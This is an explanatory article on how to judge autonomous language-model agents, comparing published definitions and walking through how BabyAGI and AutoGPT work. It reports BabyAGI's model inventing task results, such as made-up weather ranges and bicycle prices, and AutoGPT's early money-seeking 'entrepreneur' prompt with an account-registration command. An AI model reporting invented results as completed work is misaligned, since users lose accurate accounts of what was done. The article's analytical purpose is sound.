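# Autonomous language-model agents: how to judge their self-direction, adaptability and control of resources, with AutoGPT and BabyAGI as examples

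## What separates an autonomous agent from a chatbot or a workflow

An autonomous language-model agent is a system that takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out its own steps towards it. Two open-source projects, BabyAGI and AutoGPT, made the idea popular in 2023, and agents have since become ordinary commercial products. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes agents that write and run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications, and contrasts them with the "simple question-and-answer machines" of a couple of years earlier. But sellers, researchers and journalists now use the word "agent" so broadly that the label doesn't show how much a system decides for itself. To find that out, one has to look at who or what makes each decision during a task.

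### The parts of an agent

Every such system is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has been trained on a great deal of text and continues whatever text it receives. The text it receives, called the prompt, may hold a question, a set of instructions or a long document, but it has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account in one call. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software around it keeps a conversation going by sending the earlier messages again with each new one.

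A model on its own only produces text, so programmers connect it to tools that let it do things like open a web page. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as a web search or a file edit. The surrounding software lists the available tools in the prompt, with a short description of each and the inputs it needs. If the model's reply contains a request in the agreed format, the software runs the function and puts the result into the next prompt. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes tools that fetch data from tools that act on other systems, for instance by sending an email or updating a customer record. It adds that one agent can serve as a tool for another.

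Programmers call the code around the model the scaffold. This ordinary software builds the prompts, runs the tools, keeps the records and calls the model again. In an agent loop, the model chooses an action, the scaffold runs it and adds the outcome to the next prompt, and the model chooses again. In OpenAI's software kit, the loop stops when the model calls a special tool for final output or returns a reply without a tool call. Programmers commonly add a stop after an error or a maximum number of turns. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for engineers, describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

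### One request, handled in three ways

Suppose that someone types: "compare five electric bicycles under $1,500 and write a one-page recommendation".

A plain chatbot calls the model once and returns a page based on what the model learned in training, so the prices may be two years old and one of the bicycles may no longer be on sale. The model chooses the five bicycles, but everything after that is up to the user, who has to notice that a price looks wrong, check it, ask for a replacement and decide when the answer is good enough.

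In a workflow, a programmer decides the steps in advance. For example, the code might search three retailers' sites, keep the first five electric bicycles below $1,500, and call the model once per product page to extract the price, range and weight. It then checks that no field is empty and calls the model once more to write the comparison page. Anthropic calls this pattern prompt chaining and the check for empty fields a gate. The workflow runs without supervision, but the programmer has already decided where to look and what to compare. If a shop lists a bicycle at $1,400 and charges another $400 for the battery, the workflow will recommend a bicycle that really costs $1,800 unless the programmer planned for that case.

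Suppose an agent receives the same request and three tools, for searching, opening a page and writing a file. The model requests a search, opens a product page from the results, and finds that the battery costs extra. It drops that bicycle and searches for another. A review mentions a brake recall, so the model looks up recalls for the other four bicycles, a step nobody had listed. After writing the page, it returns a reply with no tool request, which ends the loop.

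| Decision | Plain chatbot | Fixed workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the goal is | User | User, within what the programmer allowed for | User |
| Which steps to take, in what order | User, one message at a time | Programmer, in advance | Model, during the run |
| Which five bicycles to compare | Model, from its training | Programmer's selection rule | Model, from what the searches return |
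| What to do about the $400 battery | User, if the user notices | Programmer, if the code has a branch for it | Model |
| When the work is finished | User | Programmer: after the last step | Model, up to the programmer's limit on turns |
| Which tools exist and what they may cost | Does not arise | Programmer | Programmer or user |

People still decide the top and bottom rows, even in the last column. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agents as systems that pursue human-defined goals in environments that humans determine. It divides the human role among a model developer, who trains the model; a system deployer, who builds the scaffold and connects the tools; and a user, who starts a run and sets its goal. An agent that appears to decide everything is usually working within many choices the deployer has already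 made.

A more agentic system is more convenient but gives its user less control. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, clicks on papers, reads them, follows up the bibliographies and edits the text. With a more agentic system, the user supplies only the topic. They no longer need to specify which papers are relevant, but they also lose the ability to do so.

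A chat interface doesn't reveal whether the system behind it is a chatbot, a workflow or an agent. The same product may answer one message with a single model call and the next with forty calls and a dozen searches. The classification therefore applies to how the system handles a particular request, and applying it to a whole product will sometimes give the wrong answer.

### Automation is one thing, autonomy another

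A system automates a task when it does the task without people. It is autonomous to the extent that it makes and carries out decisions about the task without a person making or approving them. The bicycle workflow could run every night for a year with nobody watching. It would be completely automated, but its programmer would have made almost all the decisions in advance. Conversely, a model could plan the whole comparison and tell a shop assistant which pages to look up, one after another. The model would then make most of the choices even though a person did the work.

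Writers distinguish these terms in different ways. Chan and colleagues borrow a definition of autonomy from robotics, the ability to run for a long period without a human operator, and note that many factory robots are highly autonomous by that standard. They say these robots lack agency, however, because they work strictly within a factory and affect only the product in front of them. In the terms above, such a robot is highly automated and has very little autonomy. The same paper quotes a criterion from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook that is closer to this distinction: an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. This criterion can be applied to a finished run by asking how much of what happened a person had decided before the run began.

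Some systems are hard to classify. A program that approves or refuses loan applications makes decisions without human intervention. Chan and colleagues distinguish this sort of automated decision-making from agency. They say an agentic system receives a task without instructions for how to do it, and can keep making decisions in an open-ended environment over a long time. The loan program decides each case but does not choose how to decide it. That seems right for a program with written rules, but it is less clear for one that learned its rule from data, since nobody wrote that rule. It is better to treat agency as a matter of degree than to draw a strict line.

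Shavit and colleagues say that how agentic a system is is conceptually distinct from how well it performs a task. The workflow may write the better page about bicycles. A good recommendation is evidence of capability, but a reader can learn almost nothing from the page alone about who made which decisions. Anthropic advises engineers to look for the simplest design that works, and recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters. It warns that agents cost more and can compound their own errors.

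### Definitions from the 1990s

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) listed ten definitions of an agent then in use and tested several on a payroll program, which is not normally considered an agent. The loosest definition, from Russell and Norvig, covered anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that every program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Russell and Norvig, however, offered the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization", and it remains a common starting point. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* still begins from it, with fetching information from a website and clicking a button as examples of actions.

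In 1995, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab proposed a stricter definition: an autonomous agent is a computer system that inhabits a complex, changing environment, perceives it and acts in it "autonomously", and by doing so achieves the goals or tasks it was designed for. This excludes the plain chatbot, whose environment is a single message. It is hard to say whether it excludes the bicycle workflow, which reads complex, changing retail websites to accomplish a task its programmer had in mind. The answer depends on the word "autonomously", which the definition does not explain. Franklin and Graesser likewise could not tell whether Maes had ruled out the payroll program.

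In the same year, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed a "weak notion" of agency. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) lists its four parts as autonomy, the social ability to interact with other agents, perception of the environment with a timely response to it, and proactiveness, which means taking the initiative towards a goal. Proactiveness excludes chatbots, because they wait for the next message. Social ability is an odder requirement, because an agent that researches bicycles on its own meets it only if talking to its user counts, and Wooldridge and Jennings allowed that it might. Their stronger notion adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, which moves the argument from software to the philosophy of mind.

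Franklin and Graesser proposed that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in doing so affects what it will sense later. Somebody else can design that agenda. The payroll program fails this definition because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that watches a person type and corrects errors as they appear might pass. Franklin and Graesser acknowledge that a thermostat also qualifies.

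Under this definition, the plain chatbot and the bicycle workflow resemble the payroll program, while the bicycle agent qualifies for as long as its loop runs, because each search determines what it reads next. These are the right results, but the reason for them has little to do with who makes the decisions. A workflow that checks bicycle prices every hour and rearranges its own watch list by a fixed rule would also qualify, because it runs continuously and its actions affect what it senses later, even though those actions are scripted. Franklin and Graesser call the missing property "flexible", which they gloss as "actions are not scripted", but they list it as optional, along with learning and the ability to move between machines.

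### How OpenAI and Anthropic define an agent

Companies that sell language-model agents define them mainly by that optional property. OpenAI's short definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", would by itself include a nightly backup. The longer definition in OpenAI's guide is stricter. It requires the model to manage the execution of the task, select tools as the situation changes, recognise when the task is complete, correct its actions if needed, and be able to halt and hand control back to the user. Applications that contain a model but do not let it control execution are not agents, and OpenAI gives simple chatbots, single-turn models and sentiment classifiers as examples. The bicycle workflow calls a model six times, but it is not an agent either, because the model does not control execution.

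OpenAI's *Agents*, a page for developers with entries from 2026, keeps the short wording and adds that agents work "always operating within clearly defined guardrails". OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* also includes guardrails, which humans set, and adds that agents adapt during a task. The guardrail clause is more design advice than a criterion for being an agent. Taken literally, it would mean that a system stops being an agent when its owner removes the limits, even though removing them makes it more autonomous.

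Anthropic's engineering guide divides "agentic systems" into workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes agents in the same words and contrasts them with assistants that respond to specific questions. In its example, an agent asked to help plan a wedding might research venues, compare prices and draw up a budget. By these definitions too, neither the plain chatbot nor the bicycle workflow is an agent.

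OpenAI uses "workflow" to mean any sequence of steps that a task requires, which an agent then carries out. But Anthropic uses the word for the alternative to an agent, and the bicycle example follows Anthropic's usage.

Even Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents is unclear in places. One of the workflow patterns in its guide uses an orchestrator and workers: a central model breaks a task into subtasks, hands them to other model calls and combines the results. According to the guide, the pattern's distinguishing feature is that the subtasks are not defined in advance. The programmer fixes only the order of the stages, with dividing before combining. Such a system makes some of the decisions an agent makes, but not others. BabyAGI is close to this borderline case, and simply answering whether it is an agent would leave out most of what is interesting about it.

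An Anthropic study of agents in actual use, published in February 2026, defined an agent much more broadly, as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. This definition includes any chatbot with a search tool, and also the bicycle workflow if its model calls can request the searches. Anthropic chose it because a company that supplies a model can see which tools its customers' systems request, but has a limited view of the architecture around the model and cannot reliably group separate requests into sessions. A figure for how many "agents" are in use may therefore include systems that count as workflows under Anthropic's own engineering guide.

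These differences affect users. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) describes a study that found large mismatches between what agents did and what their users expected. Some participants misunderstood when they had to take over. Others hesitated to prompt the agent because they could not tell how far it would go. The term for this hesitation in the study is "prompt gambling".

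### Three published lists of characteristics

Since no definition is generally accepted, several researchers now ask how agentic a system is, and in what respects, rather than whether it is an agent. Chan and colleagues name four characteristics that tend to increase agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how. The bicycle request is a fair example, since it contains a number, a price limit and a length, but no criteria for a good bicycle. Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without human mediation or intervention. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long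 horizon.

Shavit and colleagues prefer the word "agenticness", which they define as how well a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes and with little direct supervision. They divide it into four components: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability to novel or unexpected circumstances, and independent execution. They treat agenticness as separate from performance, but they measure goal complexity by how hard a goal the system can achieve, and independent execution by how reliably it succeeds with little supervision. A system that decided everything for itself but usually failed would therefore score low on both. That is the wrong result for judging autonomy, and it matters for the agents of 2023 because they were more autonomous than they were competent.

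Bent, a researcher at Duke University, objects that a pure spectrum sets no minimum for what counts as an agent. She cites two papers on "agents" from the same conference, one about language models in a hierarchy that make medical decisions and the other about robotic systems that learn to play hide and seek. She therefore sets three minimum requirements. A system must have an active and measurable impact on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning and execution, and maintain a representation of its environment's state that persists between interactions. She then rates the systems that meet these requirements as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions, which are environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

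Her worked examples show that separate scales distinguish systems better than a single number would. A standard robot vacuum cleaner rates as intermediate on autonomy and on temporal coherence, because it runs by itself, keeps a map and returns to its charger. It is at the threshold for goals and for interaction with its surroundings, and it is weakest on learning. A personal assistant built on a language model reaches the intermediate level on everything except learning.

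Bent's minimum requirements for an agent are less firm than the scales. She excludes old-fashioned expert systems partly because they cannot learn, but learning is not among those requirements, and the vacuum cleaner qualifies without it. The bicycle agent is also a doubtful case, because it reads public web pages and writes one file, and it is debatable whether one file "meaningfully and persistently" alters an environment. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case that depends on the implementation.

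Sorting all this under three headings helps when judging a particular system. Self-direction is how far the system itself sets its subtasks, picks its next step and decides when to stop. Adaptability is how far it changes its plan or behaviour when results or circumstances are unexpected. Resource control is how far it decides how to use tools, accounts, money, computing time and other agents. The grouping is practical rather than an established taxonomy. None of the three lists uses it, and the fit is imperfect.

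| | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum to count as an agent | None: a matter of degree | None: no clear line | Environmental impact; goal-directed behaviour; state awareness |
| Self-direction | Underspecification; goal-directedness | Independent execution | Autonomy; goal-directed behaviour |
| Adaptability | No separate entry | Adaptability | Learning and adaptation; recovery from errors, under autonomy |
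| Resource control | Directness of impact, in part | Environmental complexity, in part (use of external tools) | Environmental interaction, in part (use of tools) |
| Outside all three | Long-term planning, in part | Goal complexity; the rest of environmental complexity | Temporal coherence |

Shavit and colleagues define adaptability differently from Bent, which the adaptability row does not show. When the bicycle agent finds the hidden battery charge and looks for a replacement, Shavit and colleagues would count that as adaptability. Bent would count it as autonomy, because she includes handling surprises as they happen under autonomy and reserves adaptation for learning that improves later performance. An evaluator who reads "high adaptability" in a report needs to know which meaning the writer intended, because an agent can be very good at recovering within a run without learning anything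 for the next one.

Resource control has the weakest support in the lists. All three mention tools or direct action, but none has an entry for money, accounts or computing time. The survey by Lassiter and Bent, which gathers published metrics under Bent's five dimensions, does include several measures of resource use, such as tokens (the small pieces of text by which developers measure a model's work) per completed task. These record how much an agent uses but not who decided that it could. Such a measure gives the same result for an agent that spends $2 because its owner set a $2 cap and one that spends $2 because it judged the job worth that much.

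### Coherence over time

The most serious omission from the three headings is what Bent calls temporal coherence, or whether a system stays consistent over a long run through its memory and its awareness of the current state. An agent may choose every step itself, adjust to each surprise and control a company credit card, yet lose track of the $1,500 limit by the thirtieth step. An assessment under the three headings would miss this lapse. Temporal coherence matters to autonomy because a system that cannot keep track of its goal needs a person to remind it.

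Measurement here is at an early stage, and Lassiter and Bent list benchmarks for state awareness and memory among the things that researchers still need to build. In their section on temporal coherence, they describe a metric that represents the system's internal state at each step as a long list of numbers and computes its distance from a reference state. Anyone who sees only a commercial model's inputs and outputs cannot obtain those numbers. Their survey includes a more usable measure under learning and adaptation, called context retention accuracy, which is the number of steps that used earlier information correctly divided by the number of steps that needed it. The proposed pass mark falls as runs lengthen, from 0.95 for two or three steps to 0.85 for four to seven and 0.70 for eight or more. If nine steps of a twelve-step bicycle run depended on something the agent had read before,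 and it got six of them right, the score would be 0.67, slightly below the pass mark. A person can do that count by hand from the run's log.

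## How BabyAGI works

BabyAGI is a short Python script that keeps a to-do list and uses a language model to carry out the tasks on it, add new ones and put them in order. Its author, Yohei Nakajima, is a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital and had never worked as a software developer. He shared the first version on Twitter on 28 March 2023 as a "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent". Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). A friend who saw the prototype called it "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Nakajima kept the name but did not claim that the script was an AGI.

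In a more modest account of BabyAGI's origin, he told Fast Company Middle East that he wanted to automate parts of his job, such as researching new companies. BabyAGI's loop copies his daily routine almost exactly. He started on the first item of his list in the morning, added tasks during the day and reordered the list at night.

In early April Nakajima put a cut-down version on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had 140 lines, including 35 that were comments or blanks. Readers who want a specification of the March system may find *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, which has the form of a research paper, but the code is a better guide. According to a note at the top of the paper, GPT-4 wrote it from the code. Its outline of the loop is accurate, but it also credits LangChain, a library for connecting models to other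 software, with letting the agent "interact with its environment". The 140-line script did not use LangChain.

### The loop and its three prompts

The task list is a queue: the program takes tasks from the front and adds new ones at the back. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* contains a version of the program with the same steps as Nakajima's, which comes down to this:

```
objective = the user's goal
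task_list = ["Make a todo list"]
memory    = empty

repeat:
    if task_list is not empty:
        task      = take the first item off task_list
        context   = names of up to 5 earlier tasks, found by
                    searching memory for the objective
        result    = MODEL(execution prompt: objective, context, task)
        save result in memory under the name of the task
        new_tasks = MODEL(creation prompt: objective, task, result, task_list)
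        add new_tasks to the end of task_list
        task_list = MODEL(prioritisation prompt: objective, task_list)
    if the user set a limit on cycles and the run has reached it: stop
```

BabyAGI uses three prompts to the same model, which are often described as an execution agent, a task creation agent and a prioritisation agent. The execution prompt contains the objective, the names of some earlier tasks and the current task, and the model writes a response. The creation prompt contains the latest result, the task that produced it, the names of the waiting tasks and an instruction to write new tasks that do not overlap with those already waiting. The prioritisation prompt contains the names of all the waiting tasks and an instruction to tidy them and return them as a numbered list in a sensible order, without removing any.

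The prompts changed a little as the project grew. The Korean blogger hskimim (2023) reprinted the May 2023 version of the script in *babyagi 에 대해 알아보자*. By then, the prioritisation prompt defined a high-priority task as one that other tasks depend on or that matters more to the objective.

### The vector memory

BabyAGI saves its results in a vector store, a database that finds texts by their meaning. A separate model converts each saved text into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,536 in LangChain's version). Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the database can find related texts even if they have no words in common.

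The May 2023 script measures closeness by cosine similarity, which treats each embedding as an arrow and compares the directions of two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The formula multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of the two arrows. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the bicycle objective was embedded as (0.8, 0.6). A saved result about bicycle prices at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while an unrelated result at (−0.6, 0.8) would score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. All three arrows have length 1, so the division doesn't change these scores. The search returns the texts with the highest scores.

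BabyAGI makes surprisingly little use of its memory search. The program always searches for the objective, never for the task at hand. hskimim suggests that this keeps the agent consistent with what the user originally wanted, which is plausible, but it also means that the search does little selecting. During the first six cycles the memory holds at most five results, so the search returns all of them. After that it returns the same five every time, unless a new result matches the objective more closely than one of them.

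A more serious problem is that the search returns only the names of earlier tasks. The results are in the database, but the program never puts them into an execution prompt. Both LangChain's version and the May 2023 script work this way. After a task called "find the prices", for example, the next execution prompt contains the task's name but not the prices. The full text of a result appears in only one later prompt, the creation prompt of the same cycle, so anything the model does not write into the name of a new task is unavailable for the rest of the run.

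Even that one prompt could fail. The default model in May 2023, GPT-3.5, had a context window of about 4,000 tokens. The script reserved 2,000 for the reply and cut the prompt off after its first 2,000. In the creation prompt, the latest result came near the beginning and the instructions came at the end, so if the result was very long, the script could cut off the request for new tasks.

### Three cycles on the bicycle request

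Suppose a user sets the objective "compare five electric bicycles under $1,500 and write a one-page recommendation" and leaves the first task as "Make a todo list". The model's replies in this example are invented.

In the first cycle the memory is empty, so the execution prompt contains only the objective and the task. The model writes a short plan, which the program saves as a result and copies into the creation prompt. The model then writes four tasks based on the plan, and these become the task list.

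In the second cycle, the program takes the task "Find five electric bicycles under $1,500". The model lists five from its training, here called A to E, with notes that C may be out of production and that D's battery may cost extra. The program puts this result in the creation prompt, and the model writes three more tasks.

In the third cycle, the program takes the task "Check whether C is still on sale". The model cannot open a shop's website, so it makes up a plausible answer, that C is available for $1,350. It then adds two tasks about buying C.

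| Place | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 | After cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find five electric bicycles under $1,500 | Check whether C is still on sale (new) | Check whether D's price includes the battery |
| 2 | Record the price, range and weight of each bicycle | Check whether D's price includes the battery (new) | Record the price, range and weight of each bicycle |
| 3 | Read owners' reviews | Record the price, range and weight of each bicycle | Read owners' reviews |
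| 4 | Write the recommendation | Read owners' reviews | Find a dealer for C (new) |
| 5 | | Compare the warranties of A to E (new) | Look for discounts on C (new) |
| 6 | | Write the recommendation | Compare the warranties of A to E |
| 7 | | | Write the recommendation |

The model can attempt the task about D's battery because the task's name identifies the bicycle. But the execution prompt for the next task, "Record the price, range and weight of each bicycle", will show only that an earlier task was to find five electric bicycles, not which five the model found. The model will have to choose five again, and it may choose different ones. The program has now called the model nine times, and the recommendation task has moved from fourth place to seventh. When the program reaches that task, the model will write the recommendation from the objective and a few task names.

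### Who decides what

In every cycle, the code calls the model for execution, then task creation, then prioritisation, whatever the results. The model cannot carry out two tasks before planning again, skip the reordering when only one task is left, or ask the user a question. The programmer also decided what each prompt contains, and unhelpfully chose to pass on task names instead of results.

The model decides what the tasks are, how many there are and how to word them. It also chooses the next step, because it orders the list and the program always takes the first task. In the May 2023 script, a user could enter "human" as the name of the model, and the program would then wait for a person to type the reply to each prompt. That person would make all the decisions that the code leaves open.

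By Anthropic's definitions, BabyAGI is therefore a workflow in its sequence of calls and something like an agent in its choice of tasks. This is consistent with Nakajima's later description of the original, in *The Log is the Agent* (2026), as a while-loop (code that repeats as long as a condition holds) over a global task list.

### It could write but not act

The execution step of the early script had no tools. It only sent a prompt to the model and received text. Kahn introduces BabyAGI as software that can take actions across the internet, but later reports that Nakajima's original version "didn't actually execute its responses" and that other developers built the versions that did. Readers who saw videos of BabyAGI finding sales prospects probably saw one of those later versions.

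LangChain describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". In one run in LangChain's guide, the objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco. In the second cycle, the model wrote that it had gathered data and that temperatures would range from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In the third, it described checking current conditions and gave a range of 60 to 70. It had no access to weather data in either cycle, so it made up both ranges. They differ because the memory supplied the third execution prompt with the name of the earlier temperature task, but not the numbers.

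LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools* addresses this by replacing the single execution call with a small agent that can search the web or draw up a to-do list. The planning prompts stay outside that agent. In the bicycle example, the agent could now discover that C had gone out of production. But the outer loop still passes on only the names of earlier tasks, so the agent doesn't see what those tasks found.

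### Nothing checked whether the goal was met

The original loop was infinite, so a user had to interrupt the program by hand. None of the three prompts includes a check for whether the objective has been achieved, and the model has no command for stopping. LangChain added an optional limit on the number of cycles and set it to three for the weather report.

By May 2023, Nakajima's script stopped if the task list was empty, but the prompts made that unlikely. Each cycle removes one task, so the list grows whenever the model adds more than one. In LangChain's weather run, the model added five tasks in each of the first two cycles, and the list grew from one task to five and then to nine. The article that GPT-4 wrote about the March system lists overload as a risk if the agent creates tasks faster than it completes them.

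hskimim expected the supply of new tasks to dwindle eventually, because the model may not repeat tasks that are still waiting, but recommended setting a number of cycles anyway. The recommendation is sound, though the expectation seems optimistic. The ban on overlap covers only unfinished tasks. Apart from the one it has just completed, the model does not see finished tasks in the creation prompt, so it may well propose the same work again.

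The task list can also become empty by accident. LangChain's version keeps only those lines of the prioritisation reply that contain a full stop, which it expects after each task's number. If the model returns the tasks without full stops, the program discards them all. It then has nothing to do, but keeps running until it reaches the limit, or forever if the user has not set one.

The user pays OpenAI for the three calls in each cycle and for the embeddings, so the cost of an endless run keeps growing. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidentally running up large charges was the most immediate risk of such systems.

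### Versions that planned once

Nakajima kept the core script simple and tried out larger changes in separate versions named after animals. The first, BabyBeeAGI, came out in late April 2023. E2B's *Task management & functionality BabyAGI expansion*, an entry in a catalogue of agents, describes a more complex prompt that handled several parts of task management at once. BabyBeeAGI relied on GPT-4, which made it slower, and it sometimes failed. It could also stop when it had finished, according to the software company Taskade.

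BabyCatAGI, a program of about 300 lines, creates its task list once and then works through it, according to E2B's summary. Tasks can depend on earlier ones and use their results, which fixes the worst fault in BabyAGI's memory. A search tool finds web pages and extracts the relevant passages, and the program combines the results into a final report.

BabyCatAGI would probably handle the bicycle request better than the original BabyAGI. The comparison step could depend on the search step and so receive the names and prices of the five bicycles, and the run would end with the last task. But BabyCatAGI never adds to its plan. If the search shows that D's battery costs another $400, the program will not create a task to find a replacement, whereas the original would at least let the model propose one.

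The next two versions were BabyDeerAGI, at about 350 lines of code, and BabyElfAGI, at about 895. BabyElfAGI organised its abilities as "skills", and programmers could add new ones. According to E2B, it could also read, write and review its own code.

### A framework for agents that build their own functions

That last feature became the basis of a different project. In September 2024, Nakajima moved the original BabyAGI to an archive and reused the name for an experimental framework, which IBM's *What is BabyAGI?* calls BabyAGI 2. In the project's description, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, he writes that trying to extend BabyAGI convinced him to build "the simplest thing that can build itself".

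The new program is built around a database of functions (small pieces of working code) rather than a task queue. The database also records which functions depend on which others and which passwords or access keys they need. When a user makes a request, the model checks whether an existing function will do. If not, it breaks the job into small reusable parts, writes the missing functions and combines them. In one of Nakajima's examples, the program fetches the day's score from the sports site ESPN and emails it to someone. In another, the user describes a kind of person, such as a salesperson at a software company, and the program generates tasks that person might request and builds functions for them in advance.

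This is a larger change than any in the animal versions, because the model can now add to its own tools, whereas in the 2023 script it could only add lines to a list. Nakajima warns that the self-building features are drafts that may not work as intended, and advises against using the framework in production.

The repository was still public in 2026 but not very active. What's Trending in AI's *BabyAGI* lists about 22,300 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and gives 31 January as the date of the last code change.

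By May 2026 Nakajima was working on ActiveGraph, which he presents in *The Log is the Agent* as BabyAGI's direct successor. ActiveGraph replaces the list that BabyAGI keeps overwriting with a permanent log of events, such as a new goal, a model call or a finding. Separate pieces of code, called behaviours, run when particular changes occur and add further events. In his example, which researches three companies for an investor, one behaviour responds to the goal by creating an entry for a company, another responds to that entry by writing questions, and a third looks for answers. The run produces 671 events, including 103 model calls. Every claim in the final memos links to the document and model call it came from. On the bicycle request, a price would stay linked to its source for the whole run, whereas BabyAGI would have lost it by the next execution prompt.

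The example uses recorded replies from the model and the tools, so it demonstrates the record-keeping but not the quality of the research. Nakajima does not claim that ActiveGraph does tasks better than other systems. He also acknowledges that behaviours can trigger each other endlessly, a problem similar to one BabyAGI had. The remedy, which he calls "a blunt instrument", is a budget for each run that limits model calls, time, cost and other things.

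## How AutoGPT works

Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, at first spelled Auto-GPT, on 30 March 2023, two days after Nakajima shared BabyAGI. The first BabyAGI only wrote text, whereas AutoGPT could search the web, save files and run code. AutoGPT asked its user for permission before each action, unless the user turned that off.

Richards came from game development and ran an Edinburgh company called Significant Gravitas. He wanted a model that could respond to feedback as it arrived and pursue long-term goals without constant human help. His first goal for it seems to have been making money. An early draft of the prompt listed a balance of $100, a Gmail address and a Twitter account, and described an AI entrepreneur whose sole goal was to increase its net worth. The draft also included a command for registering new accounts on websites. That command was gone by mid-April, but the entrepreneur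 remained as an example. According to OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat* (2024), Richards made the project open source because he wanted many people to have access to powerful AI and feared that corporations would monopolise it.

AutoGPT gained GitHub stars very quickly. On 2 April, Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023) listed it with 2,104 stars, compared with 39,101 for the recommendation algorithm that Twitter had just published. Ten days later, Changelog Nightly listed AutoGPT with 35,559 stars, 6,870 of them from a single day. By 15 April it had overtaken Twitter's code, with 67,717 stars to 54,892, according to *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023). Starring a project takes one click, so these numbers are evidence of curiosity more than of use.

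### What goes into the prompt

A user starts AutoGPT by giving the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. For the bicycle request, the name might be BikeGPT and the role "an AI that researches electric bicycles". The goals might be to find five electric bicycles under $1,500, compare them, write a one-page recommendation to a file, and shut down.

The program adds a lot to this. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces the text the program sent to the model at the start of a run on 18 April. Later prompts in the same run would also include recent messages.

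| Part of the prompt | What it contains | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, role and goals | The user's own words, plus an instruction to decide independently | Mostly the user |
| Constraints | Short-term memory of about 4,000 words; no help from the user; no commands except those listed | Programmer |
| Commands | 19 commands, with the inputs each one needs | Programmer |
| Resources | Internet access, long-term memory, helper agents running on GPT-3.5, file output | Programmer |
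| Performance evaluation | Instructions to review past actions, criticise its own behaviour and use as few steps as possible | Programmer |
| Reply format | A template with fields for thoughts and for one command | Programmer |
| Date, stored memories, recent messages | Whatever applies at this step | Scaffold, at every step |
| Closing instruction | Choose the next command | Programmer |

The commands are the agent's tools. The model can request a Google search, or open a web page with a question about it. It can also read, write, search and delete files, and start, message and delete helper agents. Two commands are much more powerful than the rest, because one runs Python programs and the other runs shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. An earlier list of 16 commands had the Python command but not the shell command.

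A command called "task_complete" lets the model end the run, which the model in BabyAGI could not do. AutoGPT has no command for asking the user a question, and the constraints include the words "No user assistance". A human assistant given the bicycle request might first ask how far the buyer rides each day, but AutoGPT's model can only guess or put the question in the part of its reply that the user sees, which the user may not answer.

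### One reply

The model has to return its answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. Suppose BikeGPT has just opened the page for bicycle D and found the extra charge for the battery. Its next reply, invented here but in AutoGPT's format, might be:

```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "D costs $1,400, but the battery is another $400.",
    "reasoning": "That puts D over the $1,500 limit, so I need
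                  a fifth bicycle.",
    "plan": "- find a replacement for D
             - save the prices of all five
             - write the recommendation",
    "criticism": "I have not saved the prices of A, B and C yet.",
    "speak": "D is too expensive. I am looking for another one."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": {"input": "electric bicycle under $1,500 battery included"}
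  }
}
```

The scaffold shows the user the thoughts and the proposed command. If the command is allowed, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the message history and calls the model again. AutoGPT's *Introduction* sums up the concept as "let an LLM decide what to do over and over", while the results of its actions are fed back into the prompt.

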